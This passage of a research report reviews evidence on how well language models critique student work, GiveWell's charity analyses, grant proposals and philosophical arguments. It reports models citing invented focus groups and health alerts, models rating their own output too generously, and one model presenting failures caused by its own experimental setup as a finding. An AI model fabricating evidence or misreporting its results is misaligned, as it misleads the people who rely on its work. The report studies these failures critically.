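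In Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, physics students answered a multiple-choice question and then wrote a short argument for how they had solved it. GPT-4o commented on the arguments, with instructions to discuss only the physics and ignore grammar. In one comment, it pointed out that a student had not mentioned a relevant energy principle or any assumptions about friction and air drag. This comment identified gaps in the reasoning rather than problems with the language, as the prompt required.

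Most students rated the feedback as mostly useful and mostly accurate, and ratings were similar whether students had answered the question correctly or not. Allen and colleagues call this extremely promising, which it would be if the feedback was equally accurate for both groups. The study does not establish this, because students who had misunderstood the physics were poorly placed to notice a mistake in the feedback, and the study did not compare the comments with an instructor's.

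Feedback can also change depending on who the student is. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) reports that four popular models changed their feedback when they had information about a student's identity, learning needs or motivation. Adapting to a student's learning needs can be good teaching. But as with sycophancy, the flaws in an argument don't depend on who wrote it, and a student who gets gentler or simpler comments may never hear about them.

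## Critiques of strategy and grantmaking analyses

A strategy document argues for a course of action, such as funding a health programme or launching a product. Its critics often have to dispute a forecast, like the camera memo's claim about what cameras at every junction would do, with no known correct answer to check it against. Researchers have run few controlled studies of how well models criticise such documents.

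GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the best-documented trial. GiveWell evaluates global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to those it considers most cost-effective. It ran the trial from May to September 2025 and published the report, dated December 2025, in January 2026. The trial had no control group, but GiveWell released the models' output and its researchers' opinions of the best criticisms.

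### How the trial worked

To red team their work, or deliberately search for ways it could be wrong, GiveWell's researchers first tried giving a model a published report and asking for criticisms. Many replies repeated concerns the report already discussed, made academic points that would not affect the cost-effectiveness estimate, or exaggerated speculative problems.

The researchers then developed a longer procedure. ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature on a programme and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. A second prompt gave a model this summary, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents, such as grant approvals. It told the model to:

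1. list 20 to 30 possible criticisms without filtering them;
2. check whether the report already covered each one;
3. estimate how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness;
4. return the best 15.

Collecting the documents and running the prompts took about 15 minutes. Staff who worked on the programme then spent about an hour deciding which criticisms deserved further investigation. They tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro as critics and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful.

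### How many criticisms were worth pursuing

GiveWell reported approximate totals for five of the six programmes. The last column counts the worthwhile criticisms that staff had not already thought of.

| Programme | Criticisms made | Worth pursuing | New to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Malnutrition treatment | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
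| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total for these five | about 85 | 14 | 6 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine (three runs) | not stated | 3 | 0 |

The 14 worthwhile criticisms are 16% of the total for the five programmes, close to GiveWell's own figure of about 15%. Only about 7% were both worthwhile and new. Most of the rest dealt with something GiveWell's models already covered, were based on a misunderstanding of its work or would not have changed its conclusions. Some were about data sources that GiveWell does not use.

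GiveWell's 16% is not directly comparable with the result from Kim and colleagues, in whose study scientists found that 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. In GiveWell's test, a true and important criticism failed if the report had already dealt with it. The prompt also required a fixed number of criticisms, whereas Kim and colleagues let their models write fewer, or none. Malnutrition treatment had the most criticisms and the lowest success rate, as one would expect if there are only a few good objections to a programme and the model has to fill the remaining places.

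A shorter list would help only if the model could identify which items to keep. GiveWell reported in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI was no help in filtering its own results.

Even so, the five programmes took only a little over six hours in total, at 75 minutes each, or about an hour for each worthwhile criticism that was new to staff. This excludes time spent developing the prompts and investigating the criticisms afterwards.

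GiveWell's informal impression in December 2025 was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%. It had not repeated the test systematically, so the 30% is much weaker evidence than the 15%. GiveWell also said in its forum post that the improvement was too small to change how its researchers work. The 15% itself rests on the opinions of staff judging criticisms of their own research, who may have dismissed some good ones. They also judged only whether a criticism deserved investigation, so some of the 14 may turn out to be wrong.

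### A real flaw in a malnutrition estimate

One criticism exposed a faulty inference in GiveWell's estimate of the effect of malnutrition treatment, which was based partly on children's weights at admission and discharge. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and measurement error, and programmes admit children when their measured weight is lowest. Suppose a child's measured weight varies between 7.8 and 8.2 kilograms. If a clinic admits the child at 7.8 kilograms and discharges the child on an average day, the records will show a gain of 0.2 kilograms even if the treatment did nothing.

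This is regression to the mean, the same flaw as choosing junctions for cameras after an unusually bad year. The nutrition team had not considered it and agreed that it probably inflated their estimate. They also pointed out that their model erred in the other direction by leaving out benefits such as antibiotics and medical referrals. The criticism was correct and significant, but it did not show that the programme was less cost-effective than GiveWell thought. The team began looking for other ways to model the treatment.

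### A reasonable concern with invented evidence

One of the model's critiques of water chlorination was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. GiveWell considers this plausible and thinks delaying piped water by even two years could do substantial harm. Its staff already planned to investigate this concern, although it was not in the documents they had given the model.

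The model cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi to support the warning, but could not substantiate the claim when a researcher asked. A quick literature search found no such groups. The syphilis critique also cited World Health Organization alerts about penicillin that GiveWell believes do not exist.

A concern supported by invented evidence may still be true, but it deserves less weight. Real focus groups would have given GiveWell some reason to think that officials were already putting off investment, but without them this was only a hypothesis. A reader who checked the criticism's logic but not its sources would have missed the difference.

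Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell staff member, defended this division of labour when a forum reader complained that the water output lacked sources. Phillips said that asking for many citations at the start had produced worse criticisms, so researchers asked for sources only once a criticism looked credible. Phillips thought newer models might produce better results when asked for criticisms and citations together.

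The models also attached numbers to their criticisms, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis. GiveWell suspects the models could not work with its spreadsheets. The most complex ones have more than 1,500 lines and ten tabs, according to Phillips, and attempts to convert them with Claude Code failed because it took shortcuts or ran out of room.

### Housing and bed nets

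The bed-net criticism was useful, though questionable in its original form. The model suggested that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria credited to nets. That would seriously weaken an estimate based on malaria rates before and after a campaign. But GiveWell takes many of its figures from a review of trials, and in a trial that compares people with and without nets over the same period, better housing would reduce malaria in both groups.

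Housing could still change how well nets work today. GiveWell explains that a net in a poor house might cut mosquito bites from twelve a night to three, while a net in a good house might cut them from three to none. The first net prevents more bites, but the second gives complete protection, and the researchers don't know which saves more lives.

GiveWell's staff were more worried that conditions in general had changed since most of the trials. Of the 23 studies in the review, 18 took place before 2000, and since then mosquito species, houses and people's bedtimes have changed in some places. GiveWell already reduces its estimates to allow for differences between the trials and its own programmes, and it now plans to check whether the reduction is large enough. The model supplied one example, but the staff worked out this more important criticism themselves.

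### Searching or reasoning

Phillips reported that the method worked best where there was a large literature that GiveWell had not read closely, as with syphilis. It added little on bed nets, which staff had studied thoroughly, or on malaria vaccines, which had a smaller literature. One forum commenter took such results as evidence that language models are a "SuperGoogle," good at finding information and nearly incapable of thinking. Phillips partly agreed, and said that searching the literature and comparing it with GiveWell's reports had been enough to produce a handful of leads per programme.

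The published counts barely fit this account. Syphilis had two worthwhile criticisms that were new to staff, and no other programme had more than one. The literature search found syphilis studies that GiveWell had missed, but GiveWell's later review found further studies that the search had missed.

Some of the criticisms plainly depended on search. One was that malaria vaccines may work less well if local parasites differ from the strain they target. A 2015 trial directly supports this. In the first year, the vaccine prevented about 50% of malaria cases caused by matching parasites and 33% of those caused by others.

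The objection about regression to the mean looks more like reasoning, because the language model had to connect a general statistical idea with how GiveWell had calculated a particular figure. A criticism of syphilis tests does too. If 20 of 1,000 pregnant women have syphilis and the test wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of the others, it will produce 49 false positives and at most 20 true ones. Most of the women treated would therefore not need treatment. GiveWell's model did not explicitly allow for this.

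Even these examples don't settle the question, because the model could have drawn both points from published sources. Textbooks explain regression to the mean, and World Health Organization guidance on HIV testing discusses false positives where infection is rare. GiveWell could have learned more by running the same prompt without the literature summary, but it developed the prompt by trial and error and says it does not know which parts produced the useful criticisms.

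If the model mostly compares a document with the literature, it should do worse on strategies that have little published research behind them than it did on syphilis. These may include plans for new products and policies that nobody has tried.

### Comparison with human critics

The forum commenter who asked for sources also asked whether GiveWell had compared sifting AI output with spending the same time reading the literature. GiveWell had not done so rigorously. Phillips thought the AI was worth using for syphilis and family planning but not for bed nets or vaccinations, and that a first pass would be worthwhile for almost every programme by the end of 2026.

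The nearest thing to a comparison with human reviewers comes from GiveWell's research on seasonal malaria chemoprevention. While models were generating critiques of that research, a human team was separately looking for weaknesses in the programme's monitoring, delivery and costs. The models' critiques included some of the concerns that the human team took several weeks to identify. One example was that health workers see children take only the first of three daily doses, and the critiques suggested blood tests to check whether carers give the other two. GiveWell does not report how many of the human team's concerns the models missed, so a detection rate cannot be calculated.

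By August 2026, GiveWell was funding such tests in Burkina Faso. But staff already knew about the problem when it appeared in the model's output, so they might have funded the tests anyway.

The same commenter pointed out that the model could have repeated concerns GiveWell had published elsewhere, which would make its agreement with staff much less impressive. Phillips replied that those concerns appeared neither in the documents supplied to the model nor in GiveWell's public writing on the topics. The model is therefore less likely to have copied them from GiveWell, although other researchers may have published the same points.

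Human red teaming had already had larger consequences. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that in 2023 GiveWell's staff found four mistakes and ten areas needing more work in their research on four leading charities. They expected the findings to lead to $5 million to $40 million in grants that they would not otherwise have made, and to remove a similar amount from others, out of about $325 million. GiveWell did not expect the AI criticisms to cause major changes to its grants. The comparison is uneven because the human effort was far more intensive, but it suggests that the programmes had important flaws that a good critic could find.

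### A system that checked its own criticisms

*What We Learned* mentions that the work could be divided among several AI agents. An independent developer then built such a system and ran it on the water research. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026) argues that GiveWell's poor results came from giving one model too much material and too many jobs.

The developer's system splits the research into questions. Each question goes to an agent that gets only the relevant background and a list of points not to re-examine. A different agent looks for evidence and checks every citation. Another runs calculations on GiveWell's spreadsheet to find which figure a criticism would change. Two more agents argue over the criticism before a final one writes the summary.

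The system produced 31 criticisms, of which 30 passed the evidence check and 28 also survived an argument between two models. The developer reported no invented evidence and compared the resulting 90% with GiveWell's 15% to 30%. The two rates measure different things, because GiveWell's staff decided which criticisms were worth their time, while the developer's own agents decided which ones passed. A criticism could have real citations and survive the argument, and still be one that GiveWell had dealt with years ago. The developer acknowledges that the filters may be too permissive.

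Two forum readers raised further problems. One asked whether GiveWell's write-up had leaked into the analysis. The developer answered that the evidence checker had not consulted GiveWell and that the new system had found things GiveWell's system had not. However, the project's materials included GiveWell's published AI output, which already contained one of the four findings labelled critical, about a parasite that resists chlorine. The other reader noted that the new system used Claude and GiveWell's had used GPT, so the better results might come from the model. The developer replied that any decent model would have done as well, but did not report running the system with GPT.

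Chen and colleagues' study of programming feedback gives a more general reason to distrust a model's approval of its own work. The model judge rated its own feedback more highly than the researchers did. If models also rate their own criticisms too highly, a model that filters its own list will keep too many of them.

Models can also miss flaws in their own reasoning. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them as it would grade staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Any critic of the experiment should have asked whether the limit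 had caused the failures. These tests did not involve criticising strategy documents, but GPT-6 Astra was one of the two best models in that round, so we can't attribute the mistake to an old or weak system. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Since the trial, GiveWell has also built a system of several agents, most of which take on different critical personas. Phillips says it works better than the original but gives no figures. In August 2026 GiveWell said that a model it had trained could catch errors in cost-effectiveness calculations under human supervision, but reported "more limited success" using AI to find weaknesses in its research.

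### Planted flaws in grant proposals

A controlled experiment by Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, is a better test of whether dividing up the work helps, because it used the same model throughout. They damaged six computer science proposals written for a British research funder in 42 ways, including by inflating budgets, shortening timetables, removing key staff and making the methods vague.

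The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough that the team could run it offline to keep the proposals confidential. It reviewed each proposal in one pass, one group of sections at a time, or as a "council" of five personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. In the council, a chair combined the five reviews. Three other models judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw. The table shows how often reviews clearly identified it, excluding partial matches.

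| What the team damaged | One pass | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| The team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

Overall, the reviews found 21.2% of the flaws. Splitting the proposal into sections helped considerably, which supports the independent developer's decision to give each agent less to read. Using personas took far more computation and did no better than a single pass. This suggests that the personas in GiveWell's newer system may not help either, though a more capable model might make better use of them.

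The model missed both surface and substantive flaws, so the results do not fit the idea that models notice only surface issues. No review objected when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms, a superficial flaw, though the model may have inferred what the acronyms meant. It also usually failed to object when a proposal lost the people or skills it needed, which could make the project fail. Its best results were on fit with the funding call, but these are hard to interpret because the researchers altered the call rather than the proposal. They suspect that the model had seen many such calls in training and detected something odd in the altered ones.

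Thorne and colleagues did not give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so there is no human detection rate to compare with the 21.2%. They asked experienced reviewers for the same funder to rate individual comments from human and model reviews of two original proposals. The raters judged most of the models' comments valid. Negative comments made up 42% of the total in the one-pass model reviews and 48% in the section-by-section ones, compared with 17% in the human reviews.

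However, raters tended to agree more with praise than with criticism from every source, and this tendency was stronger for the model's comments. The correlation between how positive a comment was and how much raters agreed with it was 0.26 for human comments, 0.43 for the model's one-pass reviews and 0.61 for its section-by-section reviews.

Many of the model's distinctive comments concerned compliance, such as data protection rules and environmental sustainability, while human reviewers usually just confirmed that the ethics section was adequate. A missing detail about data storage may be a real omission, but an applicant can fix it in a sentence, and it will seldom change the funding panel's decision about whether the project deserves public money.

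## Critiques of philosophical and other contested arguments

No future event will settle whether people have free will or which theory of ethics is right, so arguments about these questions can't be checked against a known answer. Experts can still judge whether a critique weakens the argument it attacks. Models make this judgment much better than chance but worse than the experts, and they sometimes give very high marks to critiques that fail completely. The evidence on philosophical critiques that models write is scarcer and less favourable.

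### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The main evidence comes from a dataset by Cooper and colleagues, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). They call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions are conceptual, as are many questions about the risks of AI, the researchers' main interest.

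Their approach assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob could object that our moral reactions depend on more than consequences, as in the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by causing another person's death. Or he could object that the theory runs into trouble if the universe contains infinite well-being. Utilitarians and their opponents could agree that the trolley objection is more central and the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They could also agree that the infinity objection would hardly matter if Alice had limited her theory to finite cases.

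Cooper and colleagues support this by pointing out that philosophers have settled very few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. The approach works less well when a position rests entirely on a disputed claim, such as the existence of God, because a rater scoring a critique that simply denies the claim more or less has to take a side. The raters found that this caused far fewer disagreements than differing interpretations of a text did.

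### Seven ratings for each critique

Each entry in the dataset contains a position, ranging from one sentence to a long essay, and a critique of it. An expert rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
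| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The rubric defines correctness narrowly, so a critique can be correct and still worthless. "The camera memo misspells 'effect'" would score 1 for correctness and 0 for centrality. Generic complaints, such as "The position does not justify its claims," and appeals to authority, such as "Most philosophers think dualism is false," get no credit for strength. A critique with a high overall rating is therefore close to what this report calls a substantive criticism.

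The researchers multiply centrality by strength because raters can split the same judgment between the two scores in different ways. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a test that every good voting system must pass. The critic is right that it fails the test, but the test is unimportant. One rater might decide that the critique attacks a central claim, that approval voting is a good system, but barely weakens it (centrality 1, strength 0.1). Another might decide that it fully establishes a minor point (centrality 0.1, strength 1). Both raters think the critique does little damage, and the product is 0.1 in both cases.

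The product estimates how much confidence in the position an initially convinced reader should lose. A product of 0.25 means the critique refutes a quarter of the position. To set the overall rating, raters start from this number and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

Four experts rated a critique arguing that approval voting forces people to vote strategically. Their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the expert who gave 0.94 rated its centrality at only 0.34. Multiplying each expert's strength and centrality ratings gives a narrower range, from 0.21 to 0.34.

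### Where the critiques came from and how far raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues describe a version of the dataset with 951 critiques of 442 positions. Many of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and student coursework, and models wrote about half of the critiques. According to Epoch AI, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, by August 2026.

Rating a critique of a short position took 5 to 15 minutes on average, and the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* mentions that some ratings took more than half an hour. The rating form hid the source of each critique, but raters could often tell when a model had written it.

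One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything. To check how much the ratings depended on one person's opinions, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements had come from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs, and the discussion narrowed most of them to 0.3 or less.

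Three disagreements remained large. One concerned a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison.

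Another example concerned a proposal to force residential districts to match the country's ethnic mix. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters scored the critique from 0.13 to 0.70 and disagreed about whether anyone making this proposal would already have taken the objection into account. GiveWell's staff faced the same problem when they dismissed true criticisms that their research had already addressed.

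These results support the idea that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions. But the raters were a small group with similar interests who used the same detailed rubric, so other philosophers might rate the same critiques differently.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never establish a moral conclusion, or that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is." One position in the dataset claims to do exactly that:

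1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The position's author says both premises are factual, since one is about what a person believes and the other is about whether those beliefs are true.

Premise 1 contains the word "ought," but it only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks and doesn't say that anyone ought to do anything. Someone who believes there are no moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three experts gave overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the tempting critique that premise 1 already contains an "ought."

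A better critique in the dataset targets premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument has a moral premise after all. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 called the bad critique insightful and gave it 0.9 overall and a perfect score for correctness. It acknowledged in its explanation that premise 1 was "grammatically descriptive" but wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the belief it describes. It therefore distinguished the premise from the content of that belief, but drew the wrong conclusion from the distinction.

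This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. The critique looks good because it is short and clear, points to a specific premise, and makes an objection that often succeeds against other arguments of this type. A reader has to work through the logic to see that the objection fails here.

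### Scoring models as judges

To compare models, the researchers use a measure called the weighted pairwise ranking error. It takes two critiques of the same position and checks whether the model ranks them in the same order as the human expert. If h₁ is the expert's overall rating of the better critique and h₂ is the rating of the worse one, the error is:

- 0 if the model also prefers the better critique
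- (h₁ − h₂) / 2 if the model rates them equally
- h₁ − h₂ if the model prefers the worse one

Cooper rated the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 1 and 0. A model that gave the good one 0.8 and the bad one 0.9 would have an error of 1, the highest possible, while a model that gave both 0.9 would have an error of 0.5. If the expert ratings had been 0.45 and 0.43, getting the order wrong would give an error of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may mean nothing. The final score averages the errors within each position and then across positions.

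The measure ignores how high the ratings are. A model that gave the good critique 0.95 and the bad one 0.9 would have an error of 0, even though 0.9 is far too high for a critique that fails. A model that scores well could therefore badly mislead a user who asks it about a single critique.

The table gives some of the 2025 results, based on 856 pairs of critiques.

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
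| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings put half of all pairs in the wrong order, so an error of 0.080 is roughly what a judge would get by putting 23% of pairs in the wrong order, if its mistakes were spread evenly over large and small differences. The leading models scored too closely for the test to rank them reliably, but newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones.

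The experts agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them. A second measure averages the gaps between two sets of ratings, giving half the weight to the overall rating. On critiques that another researcher, Caspar Oesterheld, had also rated, GPT-5 differed from Cooper's initial ratings by an average of 0.208, while Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139.

Extended reasoning, in which a model produces a long chain of thought before its answer, made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers guess that companies train models' reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it carries over poorly to philosophy.

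However, every model's prompt already included an instruction to think step by step, so the comparison shows only that additional reasoning helped little. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which is mainly about fine-tuning a model on the dataset, includes a small test with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it gave only a number. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 0.080 because the test used fewer critiques.

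### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD makes up 20% and checks whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, a model should never consider it more probable that two claims are both true than that one of them is. DTBench makes up the other 20% and asks multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve accurate predictions of one's own behaviour or interactions with copies of oneself.

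The LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are somewhat inconsistent, the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. LMCA makes up 60% of the whole index and the other two tests make up 40%, so an ideal judge with perfect scores on those tests would get about 91 overall (51 + 40).

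The highest index score as of 10 August 2026 was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5. The team developed the index with Anthropic, which makes Claude. That score should be compared with 91 rather than 85. Opus 5 must have scored at least about 56 on LMCA, because it would have needed that to reach 73.6 even with perfect scores on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA score is still well below 85. Index scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expects models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

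All of these scores measure how well models judge critiques, which is a different skill from writing them. A model could recognise the flaw in premise 2 when someone points it out but never think of it unaided. LMCA could also measure writing by having a model write a new critique of a position and another model rate it after seeing the expert ratings of existing critiques of that position. The researchers say this produces fairly accurate ratings, but the index does not yet include a score for writing.

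### Ranking arguments from public debates

Models also have trouble judging arguments in less specialised debates. *ArgBench* (2026) combined 46 existing tasks covering five skills, such as finding arguments in a text and writing new ones. Of the five, models did worst at assessing the quality of arguments.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 1,271 arguments about 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of arguments on the same topic and chosen the better one for logic, for persuasiveness, and for contribution to resolving the disagreement. The models made the same comparisons.

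The researchers turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each argument a strength s. The probability that argument A beats argument B is:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the choices.

The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed moderately well with the crowdworkers (kappa 0.493). Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation. The models changed at most 7.75% of their answers across three runs, so random variation was not the main cause of the disagreement. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so it is unknown how often two people would agree, and a kappa of 0.493 might be close to that level. The models were also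 much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

### Critiques that models wrote

Cooper and colleagues report that the model-written critiques in LMCA were disproportionately weak. We can't infer from this how often a model's critique would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers didn't pick the critiques at random. They had models write many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and favoured those on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Many of the strong critiques were long ones that the researchers had written themselves.

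The raters noticed that some model-written critiques seemed to make a correct point by accident and then continued in a way that showed no understanding of it. They found it hard to decide how much credit to give these critiques.

Other models may overlook such weaknesses. In one part of the dataset, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 3.6-27B rated 29% of the 58 model-written critiques 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the 42 human-written ones. It may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. The researchers had selected some of the model-written critiques because they fooled model judges, so the true difference could be smaller. Even the 10% rate is high for critiques that an expert considered almost worthless.

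*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) directly tested a model's ability to write critiques. Philosophers often criticise a definition by describing a case that it gets wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 received a simple definition of one of 20 concepts, such as "friend" or "to lie," and wrote a counterexample. Another copy of the model then repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated ten times.

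The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun." The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and all five human raters accepted it. After the definition was revised, the model proposed children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game that the new definition wrongly excluded. Four of the five raters rejected this counterexample because they did not consider such play a game. Opus, acting as a judge, accepted it and appealed to the opinions of psychologists and game theorists.

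The raters were the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy. On average, they rated 32% of 60 counterexamples from the early rounds as valid. Opus rated 60% of the same counterexamples as valid. A human rater and Opus disagreed in 108 cases, and in 96 of them Opus accepted the counterexample and the human rejected it.

The human raters often disagreed with each other too, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.38. Much of this task depends on how people use ordinary words, and the raters had no detailed rubric like LMCA's. But Opus agreed moderately well with the majority of raters (kappa 0.42), which suggests that some counterexamples really were better than others and that Opus could partly identify the better ones.

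By its own generous standard, Opus found 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in later rounds. By then the definitions had lost their most obvious flaws, but the prompt still called for a counterexample every time. ChatGPT's feedback on student essays also became less accurate as the essays got better. In a longer version of the counterexample experiment, with 50 rounds and three different models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of accuracy stopped improving after two rounds.

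Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to write counterexamples under the same conditions, so a philosopher's success rate is unknown. Each invalid counterexample challenged the content of a definition, so these were rarely surface comments. A reader had to think carefully about the concept to see that the objection was wrong.

### Questions that expose what an argument assumes

A critic who isn't sure that an argument is wrong can instead ask a critical question, which is a question about something the argument takes for granted. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues described common patterns of argument and listed critical questions for each. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who skipped sunscreen yesterday, came to no harm, and tells a friend not to bother with it today. This is an argument from analogy,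 so a critic should ask whether the weather will be similar and whether the two people have similar skin. The camera memo draws a similar analogy between dangerous junctions and quiet ones, and a good critical question would be whether the quiet junctions have enough crashes to prevent.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from political debates, a radio programme and online discussions. They produced almost 5,000 questions about them, some from Walton's templates and some with the model Llama 3 70B. Journalists and fact-checkers then sorted the questions:

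- 60.9% were useful, meaning that the answer could challenge one of the passage's arguments.
- 23.2% were unhelpful, meaning that they were valid but unlikely to challenge anything.
- 15.9% were invalid, for example because they relied on bad reasoning or would fit any text.

The 60.9% includes questions from both sources, so it is not the model's success rate. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), an earlier paper, found that models often raised unrelated topics, challenged opinions the speaker did not hold, or asked questions that would apply to any argument.

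Results from a 2025 competition come closer to showing how often models alone ask useful questions. Each entry had to produce three questions per passage. According to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), a report on the winning entry, a program gave each question the label of the most similar question that people had already rated, and human evaluators judged those with no close match. *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025* (El Baff, Opitz and Diallo, 2025) describes another entry, in which several copies of a small model debated which questions to ask. Its questions were rated useful 78% of the time on the practice passages but 55% on the final ones. The final passages were probably harder, because the organisers had chosen passages whose existing questions were a more even mix of good and bad. Of those questions, 43% were useful, compared with 67% for the practice passages.

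"Useful" is also a lower standard than "substantive." A question counts as useful if its answer might challenge the argument, and it can't be a false objection because it doesn't claim that anything is wrong. "Might Dr. Smith be biased?" meets that standard for almost any argument that relies on an expert, even with no reason to suspect bias.

The models were poor at judging whether a question was useful, meaning that its answer would weaken the argument. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models to label questions using the human guidelines, none reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels. Claude did much better (0.57) when it only had to find the human-rated question that asked for the same information.

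## Training and prompting that improve critiques

To train a critic, developers need some signal of which critiques are good. They have used human-written critiques, deliberately planted errors, expert ratings and scores from model judges. Training should improve the substance of critiques if the signal depends on finding real flaws, but it may improve only how they look if the signal depends on a reader's impression.

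### Critiques written by people

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage, such as where a story takes place. The team then asked people to list the flaws in new summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws.

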